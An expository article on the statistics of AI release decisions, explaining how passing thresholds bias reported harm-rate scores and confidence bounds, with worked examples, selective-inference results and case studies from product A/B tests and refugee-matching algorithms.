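# Statistical error guarantees when evaluation scores decide which AI models are released

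## Evaluation scores as estimates

To evaluate an AI model, a developer or outside tester gives it a set of prompts, grades the answers and combines the grades into a score, such as the share of answers that were harmful. Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model, and that regulators have begun to treat such results as their main empirical evidence. The scores can determine whether a model is released, and sometimes which users, languages or tasks it may serve.

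A score from a few hundred prompts is an estimate with some error. Statisticians can design a release rule (a stated rule for deciding from evaluation results whether to release a model) so that a given unsafe model passes at most, say, 5% of the time. But such guarantees depend on conditions, and the release decision itself can undermine one of them. A model whose score errs in its favour passes more often than an equally good model whose score errs against it, so the scores of released models tend to be too favourable.

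### The score and the true rate

Suppose a developer will release a chatbot only if fewer than 5% of its answers to some kind of request are harmful. A tester draws 400 prompts, independently and at random, from requests of that kind and grades the answers. The developer might submit either of two models. Over the whole population of prompts, the unsafe one would answer harmfully 6% of the time and the safe one 3%. These are their true rates, and nobody observes them. The tester sees only the score, here the share of harmful answers among the 400. (The numbers are invented, and simple on purpose.)

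On average, the unsafe model gives 24 harmful answers in 400 and the safe model gives 12, while the 5% limit corresponds to 20. The count in any single test will differ slightly from these averages. A different draw of prompts would contain a few more or fewer requests that the model handles badly, and a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions, and splits the variance of the score into these two sources.

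The standard error measures how much the score would vary if the tester repeated the whole exercise many times. For a share it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true rate and $n$ is the number of prompts. That gives 1.19 percentage points for the unsafe model and 0.85 for the safe one. The unsafe model's true rate is therefore less than one standard error above the limit, so its score could easily fall below the limit by chance. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts. In practice the tester doesn't know $p$ and uses the score in its place.

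The formula assumes that prompts are drawn independently, but in evaluation sets they often aren't. Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The naive formula gave 0.44 points, and a formula that accounts for the grouping of questions by passage gave 1.34. If grouping increased the standard error by the same factor for 400 safety prompts, they would provide about as much information as 43 independent ones. This problem can arise when a red team writes forty scenarios and rewords each of them ten times.

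Evaluators also have to choose which quantity a score estimates. NIST, the US standards institute, separates two in its *New Report* of February 2026. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the random variation from choosing the questions. A release decision nearly always concerns generalized accuracy, since users will ask about more than the 400 test prompts. No standard error accounts for the difference in performance if users' requests are unlike anything in the population that the tester sampled.

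### Intervals, bounds and coverage

A confidence interval uses the standard error to give a range of plausible true rates. The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. It relies on the normal approximation, which treats the scatter of scores as bell-shaped. If the tester counts 12 harmful answers, a score of 3%, the interval runs from 1.3% to 4.7%.

Only the upper end of the interval matters for a release decision. A one-sided 95% upper bound puts the whole 5% allowance for error on that side, which lowers the multiplier to 1.645. For the same 12 harmful answers, the bound is 4.4%.

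The 95% is the method's coverage, which is how often intervals or bounds built this way contain the true value over repeated sampling. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that coverage describes a long run of intervals, not any single one. A tester who reports 4.4% can therefore say that the method rarely produces a bound that is too low, but not that this model has a 95% chance of a true rate under 4.4%.

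Intervals can also contain the true value less often than their nominal level implies. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated evaluations with known true values and found that nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true value only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions. They drew the true values evenly between 0 and 1, but harm rates lie near zero, where the approximation is worse. If a model gives no harmful answers, the formula gives a standard error of zero and the interval shrinks to a point, even though the true harm rate may be above zero. The Wilson interval avoids this by keeping some width even when the observed rate is 0 or 1. *Membrane* (2026), a paper on defences for AI agents, uses it: a guard that lets through none of 320 harmful prompts still has an upper bound of 1.2%.

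Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals over the "exact" Clopper-Pearson interval, which they consider unnecessarily wide. In a release test, the extra width holds back some safe models but lets through fewer unsafe ones, so a cautious developer might well accept it. If a model gives 13 harmful answers in 400, the normal upper bound is 4.7% and the model passes a 5% limit. The Wilson bound is just over 5% and the exact bound is 5.1%, so the model fails under either. For a model whose true rate is exactly 5%, the normal bound has 93.9% coverage and the exact bound has 96.4%.

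### Tests and their two kinds of error

A developer can also make this decision with a hypothesis test, which starts from the hypothesis that the model is unsafe, with a true rate of harmful answers of 5% or more. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable as the observed one if the true rate is exactly 5%. It is 3.6% for 12 harmful answers and 6.1% for 13, so if the developer requires a p-value of 5% or less, the model passes with 12 harmful answers or fewer.

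Those are the same results for which the exact upper bound is below 5%. Bowyer and colleagues point out that tests and intervals correspond in this way and share the same weaknesses. A *bound rule* means releasing a model only when the upper bound is below the threshold. A *point rule* is simpler and means releasing a model whenever the score itself is below the threshold.

A p-value of 3.6% is calculated on the assumption that the model is unsafe, so it does not mean that the model has a 3.6% chance of being unsafe. Greenland and colleagues list this misreading first among common mistakes. The chance that the model is unsafe depends, among other things, on how many unsafe models developers submit.

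Either rule can go wrong in two ways. Rejecting a hypothesis that is true is a type I error; here that means releasing an unsafe model. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a hypothesis that is false, which here means releasing a safe model. Exact calculation for 400 prompts gives these chances of release:

| True rate of the model | Point rule (19 harmful answers or fewer) | Bound rule (12 or fewer) |
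|---|---|---|
| 6%, unsafe | 17% | 0.4% |
| 5%, exactly at the limit | 47% | 3.6% |
| 3%, safe | 98% | 58% |

The normal approximation gives 20% instead of 17%, which shows how rough it is at these counts. The point rule releases nearly every safe model and about one in six of the unsafe ones. The bound rule almost never releases the 6% model, but it rejects the safe one four times in ten. Moving the cut-off reduces one error but increases the other, so the tester needs more prompts to reduce both.

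Rarer harms require larger tests. Kaur analyzes the strictest rule, which is to release a model only if it shows no harm in testing. A model with a true harm rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of passing a test of 299 prompts. The number of prompts needed to keep that chance below 5% is inversely proportional to the harm rate.

Which error is called type I depends on the tester's null hypothesis, and this causes confusion. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for measuring how much a model helps people do harm, argues that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, and asks for at least 95% power with a type I error of 5%. Its tests look for harm, so power is the chance of catching a dangerous model, and a type I error is a false alarm. For a release test, this means the dangerous model should pass at most 5% of the time and the safe one should pass 95% of the time.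 With 400 prompts, the bound rule easily meets the requirement for the 6% model but falls far short for the 3% model.

### When the data make the choice

All of these figures rest on the condition that the tester decided what to estimate, and that the estimate would be used, before anyone saw the data. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, describe this as the setting of classical statistics, in which the analyst specifies models, hypotheses and parameters in advance. Greenland and colleagues write that any p-value assumes, among other things, that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analyses to present. A release decision can break the condition in several ways.

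A passing threshold is enough to bias reported scores, even with one model and one test. The bound rule keeps its type I error here because the developer fixed both the rule and the model beforehand. The bias arises when someone quotes a model's score because the model passed. Whenever the unsafe model passes the point rule, its score is below 5% and therefore below its true rate. Benjamini (2020), in *Selective Inference*, lists highlighting results that pass a threshold among the forms of selection that are visible in published work but still go uncorrected.

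Developers also pick the best of several candidates. They may run twenty fine-tuned versions of a model through the same 400 prompts and keep the one with the lowest score. They then need to estimate the true rate of whichever version scored lowest, which they could not have identified in advance. Neufeld and colleagues simulated this kind of selection and computed the classical 90% interval for the winner. The interval contained the winner's true value in fewer than 1% of runs when the candidates did not really differ, and in 89% of runs when one candidate was clearly ahead, because the same candidate then won almost every time. Successive versions of one model are probably closer to the case where the candidates do not differ.

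Errors can also arise when people choose the question after seeing the data. Suppose the 400 prompts cover eight languages, with 50 prompts in each, and the developer releases the model only in the languages where it scored well. At a true rate of 6%, the standard error for 50 prompts is 3.4 points, so some languages will look safe by luck. This can happen even when no models or groups are compared. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, call selection adaptive when decisions about which analyses to run, change or report depend on results already seen in the same data. One of their examples is redefining an outcome after looking at preliminary results, as a tester does by dropping an ambiguous category of harm after reading the transcripts.

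The *winner's curse* is the tendency of selected options to look better in the data used to select them than they really are. Thaler (1988) gives the example of a class of students bidding on a jar of coins. The average bid will very likely be below the value of the coins, since people are cautious, while the winning bid will be above it. Each guess may have been reasonable, but the jar goes to someone who guessed high. Unlike the coins, which are worth the same to every bidder, candidate models have different true rates, so the model with the best score may really be the best, but its score is still likely to be better than its true rate.

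AAPG Explorer credits the term "winner's curse" to a 1971 paper by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. *On Competitive Bidding* quotes their hypothesis that a company's estimates may be right on average over all the tracts it bids on, yet too high for the tracts it wins. Statisticians had met the problem earlier. Neufeld and colleagues cite Koopmans, who conceded in 1949 that researchers constantly take hints from the data about which hypotheses to test on those same data, and Breiman, who in 1992 called the practice "a quiet scandal in the statistical community".

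Selective inference developed to keep error rates and intervals valid when analysts use the same data to choose which question to ask or which quantity to estimate. *Valid post-selection inference* (2013) proposed intervals wide enough to remain valid whatever selection the analyst makes. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014) instead adjusts for the selection the analyst made, on the principle that "the answer must be valid, given that the question was asked". In its opening example, an analyst ignores every result within one standard error of zero and tests only the rest. To keep the error rate at 5% among the remaining results, the analyst needs a cut-off of 2.41 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96.

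## How a release threshold distorts the score

Suppose the developer submits the unsafe model, with its true rate of 6%, and applies the point rule. The model passes if it gives 19 or fewer harmful answers in 400. Its score would average 6% over many repetitions of the test, so the score is accurate on average. But the developer runs the test once, and may publish the score only if the model passes. A passing score is at most 4.75%, so any score this model passes with is at least 1.25 percentage points below its true rate, and the average gap is larger.

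### The average score of a model that passes

The size of the gap follows from a standard result about a normal distribution with one end cut off. Let $p$ be the model's true rate, $c$ the threshold and $\sigma$ the standard error of the score. Write the score as $p + \sigma Z$, where $Z$ is the error in the score, measured in standard errors. The model passes when its score is below $c$, which is the same as $Z$ being below

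$$a = \frac{c-p}{\sigma}.$$

$a$ is the signed distance from the true rate to the threshold, in standard errors. It is negative for an unsafe model, which passes only if the error is favourable, and positive for a safe one. The probability of passing is $\Phi(a)$, the area under the standard bell curve to the left of $a$, and $\phi(a)$ is the height of the curve at $a$.

To find the average error among passing results, integrate $z$ over the part of the curve to the left of $a$ and divide by the area of that part. The integral is easy because $z\phi(z)$ is the derivative of $-\phi(z)$:

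$$E[Z \mid Z<a] = \frac{1}{\Phi(a)}\int_{-\infty}^{a} z\,\phi(z)\,dz = -\frac{\phi(a)}{\Phi(a)}.$$

Converting back from standard errors to percentage points gives the mean score given release, which is the average over only those repetitions in which the model passes:

$$E[\text{score} \mid \text{release}] = p - \sigma\,\frac{\phi(a)}{\Phi(a)}.$$

For the unsafe model, $\sigma$ is 1.19 points and $a$ is −0.84. The model passes 20% of the time, and the curve's height is 0.28. Dividing the height by the chance of passing gives 1.40, and multiplying that by $\sigma$ gives a bias of 1.7 points, so the model scores 4.3% on average when it passes. The exact binomial calculation gives a 17% chance of passing and the same average score. For the safe model, $a$ is 2.34. By the same approximation, it passes 99% of the time and the bias is 0.02 points (0.05 in the exact calculation), which is negligible.

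The safe model's score has almost no bias because the threshold removes almost none of its possible results. A model with a true rate exactly at the threshold loses half of its results, and the bias is 0.8 standard errors. As the true rate rises above the threshold, the ratio $\phi(a)/\Phi(a)$ grows almost as fast as the distance between them, so the average passing score stays just below the threshold. A model that answers harmfully 8% of the time would pass only about 1% of the time, with an average passing score of about 4.5%. That is nearly the same as the 6% model's average, but it is 3.5 points too low instead of 1.7. The passing score therefore contains very little information about how far above the limit an unsafe model is.

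van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove the corresponding result for studies that report only statistically significant effects. The exaggeration, relative to the size of the true effect, shrinks as the power of the study rises. In a release test, the chance that a given model passes has the role that power has in these studies.

A larger test makes false releases rarer, but the scores of falsely released models remain too low. With 1,600 prompts instead of 400, the standard error halves and the 6% model passes only 4.6% of the time. When it does pass, it scores 4.75% on average, which is still 1.25 points too low. No number of prompts can bring this bias below one point, because every passing score is below 5% and the true rate is 6%.

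A stricter rule has a similar cost. The exact calculation for 400 prompts gives these averages under the point rule (19 harmful answers or fewer) and the bound rule (12 or fewer):

| True rate | Point rule: chance of release | Mean score if released | Bound rule: chance of release | Mean score if released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 17% | 4.3% | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 47% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| 3% | 98% | 3.0% | 58% | 2.4% |

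Under the bound rule, even the safe model's average passing score is 0.6 points below its true rate, because the model now fails the rule four times in ten. The unsafe model hardly ever passes, but when it does, its average score is less than half its true rate and only 0.4 points above the safe model's, a difference of fewer than two answers in 400.

A published score can't be corrected just by inverting the formula, because the formula requires the true rate. Methods for getting around this belong under reporting performance after release.

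### The upper bound after release

Selection also affects the upper bound that accompanies the score. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the tester knows the standard error $\sigma$. The 95% upper bound is then the score plus $1.645\sigma$, which falls below $p$ whenever the score is below $p - 1.645\sigma$. For the 6% model, this happens at scores below about 4.05%, which occur in 5% of repetitions.

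The model passes in every repetition where the bound misses, because 4.05% is below the 5% limit. The bound misses in 5% of all repetitions and the model passes in 20% of all repetitions, so the bound misses in 25% of the repetitions the model passes (5% divided by 20%). The bound therefore covers the true rate in 95% of all repetitions, but in only 75% of those the model passes.

In general, the miss rate given release is

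$$\frac{0.05}{\Phi(a)}$$

as long as the model passes at least 5% of the time. For the safe model this is 5.05%, so the bound remains almost as reliable as before. If a model passes less than 5% of the time, every passing score is low enough for the bound to miss, and the miss rate given release is 100%. The 6% model reaches this point with 1,600 prompts. It passes 4.6% of the time, and each time its upper bound is below 6%. With 400 prompts, the chance that it passes with a wrong bound was 5%, so the chance of that combination has hardly changed. What the larger test has removed is nearly all the cases in which the model passed with a correct bound.

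In a real test, the standard error has to be estimated from the data, so the choice of bound matters a good deal. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) bound misses, meaning it falls below 6%, if the model gives 15 or fewer harmful answers, which happens 3.1% of the time. Dividing by the 17% chance of passing gives a miss rate of 18% given release. The textbook normal bound misses at up to 17 harmful answers, which happens 8.1% of the time overall and 47% of the time given release. It computes the standard error from the score itself, so when the score is too low, the standard error and the margin are too small as well.

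Half of a two-sided 95% interval's misses occur when the score is too high, and an unsafe model with such a score fails the test. Only the 2.5% of misses on the low side remain, so the miss rate given release is 2.5% divided by the chance of passing, or 12.5% for the 6% model. This exceeds 5% exactly when the model passes less than half the time. Van Zwet and Cator prove the same boundary for significant results, where the usual interval covers the true value too rarely when power is below 50%. Quoting only the upper bound does not reduce the miss rate in this way, because a one-sided bound misses only when the score is too low.

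Statisticians have long known about this general problem. *False discovery rate-adjusted multiple confidence intervals for selected parameters* (Benjamini, Yekutieli and colleagues) shows that confidence intervals lack their assumed coverage when researchers report them only for quantities selected after viewing the data.

### Unsafe models that pass the bound rule

The bound rule has the same problem, even though it takes the uncertainty in the score into account. For an unsafe model, coverage given release is zero. The rule releases a model only if the upper bound is below 5%, and an unsafe model has a true rate of 5% or more, so whenever an unsafe model passes, its true rate is above its upper bound. This holds for any sample size, confidence level or method of computing the bound.

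The rule's guarantee still holds with the exact bound, and any given unsafe model passes less than 5% of the time. But that guarantee describes the procedure before the test. It does not cover the bounds of unsafe models that have passed, all of which are wrong. *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduces the problem with a similar case. If an analyst reported an estimate only when it exceeded the true value by at least 1.65 standard errors, 5% of estimates would qualify and all of them would be too high.

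The bound is much more reliable for a safe model. When the 3% model passes the bound rule, the exact bound is below 3% in about 8% of cases, somewhat more than the nominal 5%. A reader who sees a released model with an upper bound of 4.4% therefore can't tell from the published result whether the model is safe and the bound is very probably right, or the model is unsafe and the bound is certainly wrong.

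Neufeld and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where the analyst picks the highest-scoring of several candidates. One candidate had a true value of 4, the others had true values of 0, and the standard error was 1. Nominal 90% intervals, widened to allow for the number of candidates, contained the winner's true value in 98.3% of all runs but in only 81.1% of the runs where an inferior candidate won. In those runs, ordinary intervals never contained it. Neufeld and colleagues call this being "wrong twice" because the analyst chooses the wrong candidate and also has misplaced confidence in its value. They conclude that coverage should hold given the selection, though whether a release rule should aim for that is a separate question.

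### Product experiments with a second measurement

The calculations so far assume a known true rate. Checking them against real decisions requires a substitute for that rate, and the best one is a second measurement that did not influence the selection. Technology companies can get one more easily than most organizations because they run thousands of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly assigned users. A higher number is usually better in these tests, so selection makes estimates too high rather than too low.

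Deng and colleagues took 1,026 experiments by one product team and randomly split the traffic in each into two halves, A and B. They selected the 168 experiments with a p-value below 0.1 for a measure of user engagement in half A. They treated the estimate from half B as the truth because, although noisy, it was unbiased, since they had not selected on it. Without selection bias, the two estimates would agree on average, but the effects in half B were typically closer to zero than those in half A, for both positive and negative effects. The gap was wider for experiments with fewer than twenty million users, and it nearly disappeared for the largest effects.

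This agrees well with the formula, since a change is less likely to pass the threshold without a chance error in its favor when the sample or the true effect is small. If none of the 1,026 changes had had any effect, about 103 would still have passed at a p-value cut-off of 0.1. Deng and colleagues had to use half of the traffic, which made each estimate noisier, so the bias in the full experiments would have been smaller. The cut-off was also part of their analysis and does not show which features the company launched.

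Online platforms choose experiments with "significant successful results" to launch, according to an article by Milan Shen quoted in a comment on the blog post *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse” arising from selection*. *Winner's Curse* (Lee and Shen, 2018) estimated the resulting bias in the total effect of features launched at Airbnb. Deng and colleagues explain that Lee and Shen's correction averages the bias over all experiments, counting it as zero for those that fail, instead of averaging only over those that pass. The correction therefore applies to the total effect of a group of launches, not to each launch separately.

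In the running example, the 6% model's bias given release is 1.7 points, but averaged over all its tests, including those it fails, it is 0.33 points. If a developer tested 100 such models under the point rule, about 20 would pass, and their scores would understate their true rates by about 33 points in total. Adding 0.33 points for every model tested corrects that total, but a user of one released model needs to know about the 1.7 points. A company adding up a year's revenue gains can reasonably care only about the total. Harm rates are harder to treat this way, because an accurate total doesn't help the user of an unsafe model.

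The total can still matter for decisions. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), an Amazon paper, is about companies that divide resources among product groups based on the total estimated impact of each group's launched features. A company is more likely to launch a feature when it overestimates the feature's impact, so these totals can significantly overstate what a group has achieved and distort the allocation.

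*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) uses 167 Meta experiments from several business units. Each experiment had about 940 experimental units (a unit could be a cluster of users or advertisers). Meta had later repeated every experiment on a new sample, and the paper treats the later result as the true effect. The original estimates differed from the later results by 0.00128 on average, ignoring the direction of the difference. The team then pulled the estimates towards zero, by an amount that depended on the noise and size of each effect, which reduced the average difference by about a fifth, to 0.00101.

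That improvement is weaker evidence of threshold bias than it may appear. Pulling noisy estimates towards zero can reduce their average error even without selection, and Mudd and colleagues do not report that the 167 experiments had passed a launch threshold. They also found that the intervals were roughly calibrated under every method, including the uncorrected one. A strict threshold and low power should have made the uncorrected intervals miss too often.

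Their simulations do apply a threshold. The team drew 10,000 true effects and kept the experiments whose estimates passed a significance test at the 5% level. The uncorrected estimates from those experiments were too high. When the team increased the sampling noise in a further simulation, the uncorrected intervals contained the true effect less often. The bias is certain because the true effects in the simulations are known, but its size depends on the distribution of effects that the team chose. Of the product data, the split experiments of Deng and colleagues match a release decision more closely, because the selection step is known and the second measurement is independent of it.

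### Promised and actual gains in refugee matching

Selection can also distort the estimate of a whole policy's benefit. In 2018 a research team proposed an algorithm to assign refugees in the United States to the locations where they are most likely to find work. A machine-learning model predicts each refugee's chance of employment in every location, and an optimizer finds the assignment with the highest predicted total employment, subject to each location's capacity. The team used the same predictions to estimate how much the algorithm would raise employment. Published estimates of the increase from algorithms of this kind range from 22% to 75%.

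Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, tested this way of evaluating a policy on synthetic refugees, whose true chances of finding work they could set. Each refugee's chance was the average of one number for the person and one for the location, so no refugee was better suited to one place than another. Because every location was also filled to capacity, no assignment could change the expected employment rate, and the true gain was zero. They trained prediction models on 33,000 refugees, assigned another 1,000 among 43 locations, and repeated the assignment and evaluation 250 times. With the type of model used in the 2018 proposal, the predicted gain was around 60%.

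This study uses an optimizer rather than a release threshold. The optimizer compares many predictions and favours those that are too high, which is closer to picking the best of many candidates than to passing a single test. The comparison with a threshold is still useful because both procedures accept favourable errors more easily than unfavourable ones, though an optimizer has far more errors to choose from.

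Optimizing a score can expose an error that new data may not correct. Bastani and colleagues give an example in which the outcome rises steadily with the amount of some treatment until just before the maximum, then drops to zero. If the drop occurs in the last 1% of the range, a straight line fits the data almost perfectly. An optimizer that uses the line picks the maximum amount, where the predicted outcome is 99.5% of the best possible but the actual outcome is zero. Fitting a line to a second sample gives the same prediction, because the error comes from the shape of the line and not from noise. The same problem could arise when an AI developer uses an automated grader. If the grader consistently misses one kind of harmful answer and tuning has made the model more likely to give such answers, new prompts won't reveal the problem as long as the same grader marks them.

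The simulation by Bastani and colleagues shows that the method can estimate a large gain where none exists, but they note that it does not prove the real algorithms ineffective. They sent their criticism to the designers before publishing it. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), a group that includes some of those designers, responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* with new estimates from real resettlement records.

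The truth isn't known for the real data, so the group needed a substitute. The resettlement agency had assigned refugees in a way unrelated to their expected employment, and some had by chance gone to the location the algorithm would have chosen. Inverse probability weighting (IPW) uses only these refugees' outcomes and gives more weight to those whose location was unlikely. Augmented weighting (AIPW) starts from the model's predictions and uses the same refugees to correct them. A local version bases the weights on how often the agency and the algorithm agreed in each location. The table gives the estimated gains in employment, in percentage points, for the original study's records and for a newer analysis of all 2016 assignments. Actual employment was about 34% in both.

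| Method | Original records: gain (95% interval) | 2016 records: gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own predictions | 13.2 (none given) | 8.4 (none given) |
| AIPW | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| AIPW, local version | 10.8 (1.1 to 20.6) | 8.6 (2.4 to 14.8) |
| IPW | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the original results were not an artifact of the winner's curse. The estimates give this some support, since the model's predictions are not consistently higher than the other estimates. In a variant of the original analysis that pooled the smallest locations, all three weighted estimates were higher than the model's. The researchers suggest that their prediction models, which pull extreme predictions towards the average, may have understated the differences between locations and so cancelled the optimizer's bias.

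But the intervals are too wide to exclude a serious bias. For the original records, the AIPW interval includes both a small loss and a gain well above the one predicted. Pooling the smallest locations in the 2016 records lowered the IPW estimate to 1.6 points, with an interval from −7.7 to 10.9, while the model predicted 7.8. Bastani and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty. With tens of thousands of records, a prediction model can look accurate and stable, but a check that counts only refugees for whom the agency happened to choose the same location as the algorithm relies on few people. If all 43 locations were the same size, the two choices would match for only about 23 refugees in 1,000.

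## Choosing which error to guarantee against

The bound rule rarely errs across all the tests an unsafe model might take, but its upper bound is wrong every time such a model passes. Statisticians have defined many error rates that differ mainly in what they divide by, and a guarantee on one can leave another very high.

### The false-release rate and the unsafe share

The *false-release rate* is the probability that a release rule releases a given unsafe model. A tester can guarantee a limit on this rate by fixing the rule before the test, without knowing anything about the other models that developers submit.

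The *unsafe share among released* is the proportion of released models that are unsafe. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, half of them unsafe, to a test with a false-release rate of 5% and a power of 60%. On average, the test releases 25 of the 500 unsafe models and 300 of the 500 safe ones. The unsafe share is then 25 in 325, or 7.7%, which is higher than the 5% false-release rate. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, credits Storey with the general version of this quantity, the "positive false discovery rate".

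Bayes' rule gives the unsafe share for any mix of models. Let $\pi$ be the proportion of submitted models that are unsafe, $\alpha$ the false-release rate and $w$ the power. Then the odds that a released model is unsafe are

$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{released})}{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{released})}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{\alpha}{w}.$$

With a false-release rate of 5% and a power of 60%, the last factor is 1/12, so passing the test divides the odds that a model is unsafe by 12. If 10% of submitted models are unsafe, the odds fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 108, and 0.9% of released models are unsafe. If 90% are unsafe, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 3 to 4, and 43% of released models are unsafe. The table gives the unsafe share among released models at the same false-release rate.

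| Unsafe among submitted | Power 20% | Power 60% | Power 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 20% | 7.7% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 69% | 43% | 32% |

Low power raises the unsafe share of released models because it removes safe models from the group without removing any unsafe ones. At a power of 20%, passing the test divides the odds that a model is unsafe by only four. At a power of 5%, safe and unsafe models would pass equally often, so the unsafe share would be the same among released models as among submitted ones. If the false-release rate stays the same, a pass is less reassuring when the test fails more safe models, even though such a test may seem cautious.

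The table is a worst case in one respect, since it assumes every unsafe model passes 5% of the time, the most the guarantee allows. Models well above the limit pass much less often. The 6% model passes the bound rule 0.4% of the time, and the 3% model passes it 58% of the time. If 90% of submissions were the 6% model and the rest were the 3% model, about 6% of released models would be unsafe. But real safe models may be closer to the limit than the 3% model, and a model just under the limit passes hardly more often than one just over it. If developers tune their models until they barely meet the limit, the test can do little to separate safe models from unsafe ones, though the difference in harm between them is then small too.

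A tester could instead aim for 5% of released models to be unsafe. At 60% power, that requires a false-release rate of 3.2% if half of submissions are unsafe and 0.35% if 90% are. The tester therefore needs to estimate the share of submissions that are unsafe, which isn't necessary when limiting only the false-release rate.

### Error rates for several models

Other standard error rates describe a whole group of tests. Let $R$ be the number of models released based on those tests and $V$ the number of released models that are unsafe.

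The *family-wise error rate* is the probability that $V$ is at least 1, meaning at least one unsafe model passes. If 20 unsafe models each have an independent 5% chance of passing, this rate is 64%. The *false discovery rate* is the expected value of $V/\max(R,1)$, the proportion of released models that are unsafe, which is set to zero when no model passes. Benjamini and Hochberg introduced it in 1995. Yekutieli traces the concern behind it to Soric, who observed in 1989 that because the scientific record consists mainly of discoveries, a large part of science could be untrue if many discoveries are false.

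For a developer that will release at most one of its candidates, the family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate are equal, because the proportion of released models that are unsafe can only be 0 or 1. The two rates can differ greatly for a regulator that approves many models. If it approves 200 models a year with a false discovery rate of 5%, about ten of them will be unsafe, and the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of approving at least one unsafe model, will be close to 100%.

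The *false coverage rate* applies the same idea to confidence intervals. It is the expected proportion of intervals that miss the true value, among those constructed after selection. Yekutieli simulated 100,000 true values, most of them close to zero, and measured each one with noise. A standard procedure then selected 932 of the measurements. Ordinary 95% intervals contained 95,089 of the 100,000 true values but only 610 of the 932 selected ones, so 35% of the selected intervals missed. Intervals widened to control the false coverage rate at 5% missed 4.6% of the time.

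*Conditional coverage* is stricter than a limit on the false coverage rate. It requires a model's interval to contain the true rate in at least 95% of the repetitions in which the model passes, whatever that rate is. A false coverage rate of 5% is an average over all selected models, so some models' intervals can be wrong far more often if others' are nearly always right.

In these rates, an error either happens or doesn't. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) replaces this yes-or-no error with a risk $L$ between 0 and 1. Its examples are mostly decisions about single predictions, such as whether to give a clinician a machine-written radiology report, but the definitions also work for whole models. The *marginal deployment risk* is the expected value of $L$ for a submitted case, counting $L$ as zero if the case is not deployed. Multiplied by the number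 of submissions, it gives the expected total risk. The *selective deployment risk* is the expected average of $L$ over the deployed cases only.

Suppose that 90% of submissions are the 6% model, 10% are the 3% model, and the developer uses the point rule. About 25 of every 100 submissions pass, 15 of them unsafe. If $L$ is the model's true harm rate, the marginal risk is 1.2% and the selective risk is about 4.8%. If $L$ is instead 1 for an unsafe model and 0 for a safe one, the marginal risk is 15% and the selective risk, which is then the false discovery rate, is 61%. The average harm rate of released models is below the 5% limit even though most released models are above it.

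Bai and Jin recommend the marginal version when total risk must stay within a fixed budget, and the selective version when only low-risk cases should be deployed. They note that a procedure can satisfy a marginal limit while deploying a few comparatively risky cases. A developer could also reduce its marginal risk by submitting many models that have no chance of passing, without making the released models any safer.

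### Validity for each decision

A guarantee can hold for each kind of decision separately or only on average over decisions. Fithian, Sun and Taylor's *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* adopts the first, stricter kind, on the principle that an answer must be valid given the question. It therefore controls the *selective type I error rate*, the probability of rejecting a true hypothesis given that the analyst chose to test it. In its opening example, the usual cut-off of 1.96 standard errors gives a selective error rate of about 16%.

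The same thing can happen before a release test. Suppose a developer privately runs the 400 prompts and sends the result to a regulator only if the score is below 5%. The regulator then applies the bound rule to that result. A model exactly at the limit scores below 5% in 47% of runs and passes the bound rule in 3.6% of runs, so the regulator approves 7.6% of the submissions of such a model. If the regulator ran a fresh set of prompts instead, it would approve 3.6% of them.

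The argument for conditioning is that a result should not count as evidence twice. If a good score is the reason for asking a question, the fact that the score was good can't also help answer it. Only the remaining information in the data can. Some statisticians object that it is strange for the choice of question to be random. Fithian and colleagues reply that the choice is also random in data splitting, where the analyst chooses a question using one part of the data and answers it using the rest, and when an earlier experiment prompts the question. Anyone who accepts those practices has no special reason to reject conditioning.

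Conditional guarantees also need no coordination between groups. Fithian and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, if every research team controls its own selective error rate, the whole discipline controls it in the long run. They note that this is not true of the family-wise error rate or the false discovery rate. Similarly, if a method has 95% conditional coverage at every true rate, then on average at least 95% of the bounds published for released models are correct, however many of those models are unsafe. This gives outsiders an assurance that a 5% false-release rate does not.

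But conditional bounds can be very wide. Under the bound rule with 400 prompts, a model with 8 harmful answers has an exact conditional 95% bound of just under 5%, compared with an ordinary bound of 3.6%. With 9 or more harmful answers, the conditional bound is above 5%, and with 12, the most the rule allows, it is 100%. On the rare occasions when a very unsafe model passes, it usually scores at the edge of the passing range, so a score there can't rule out a high true rate.

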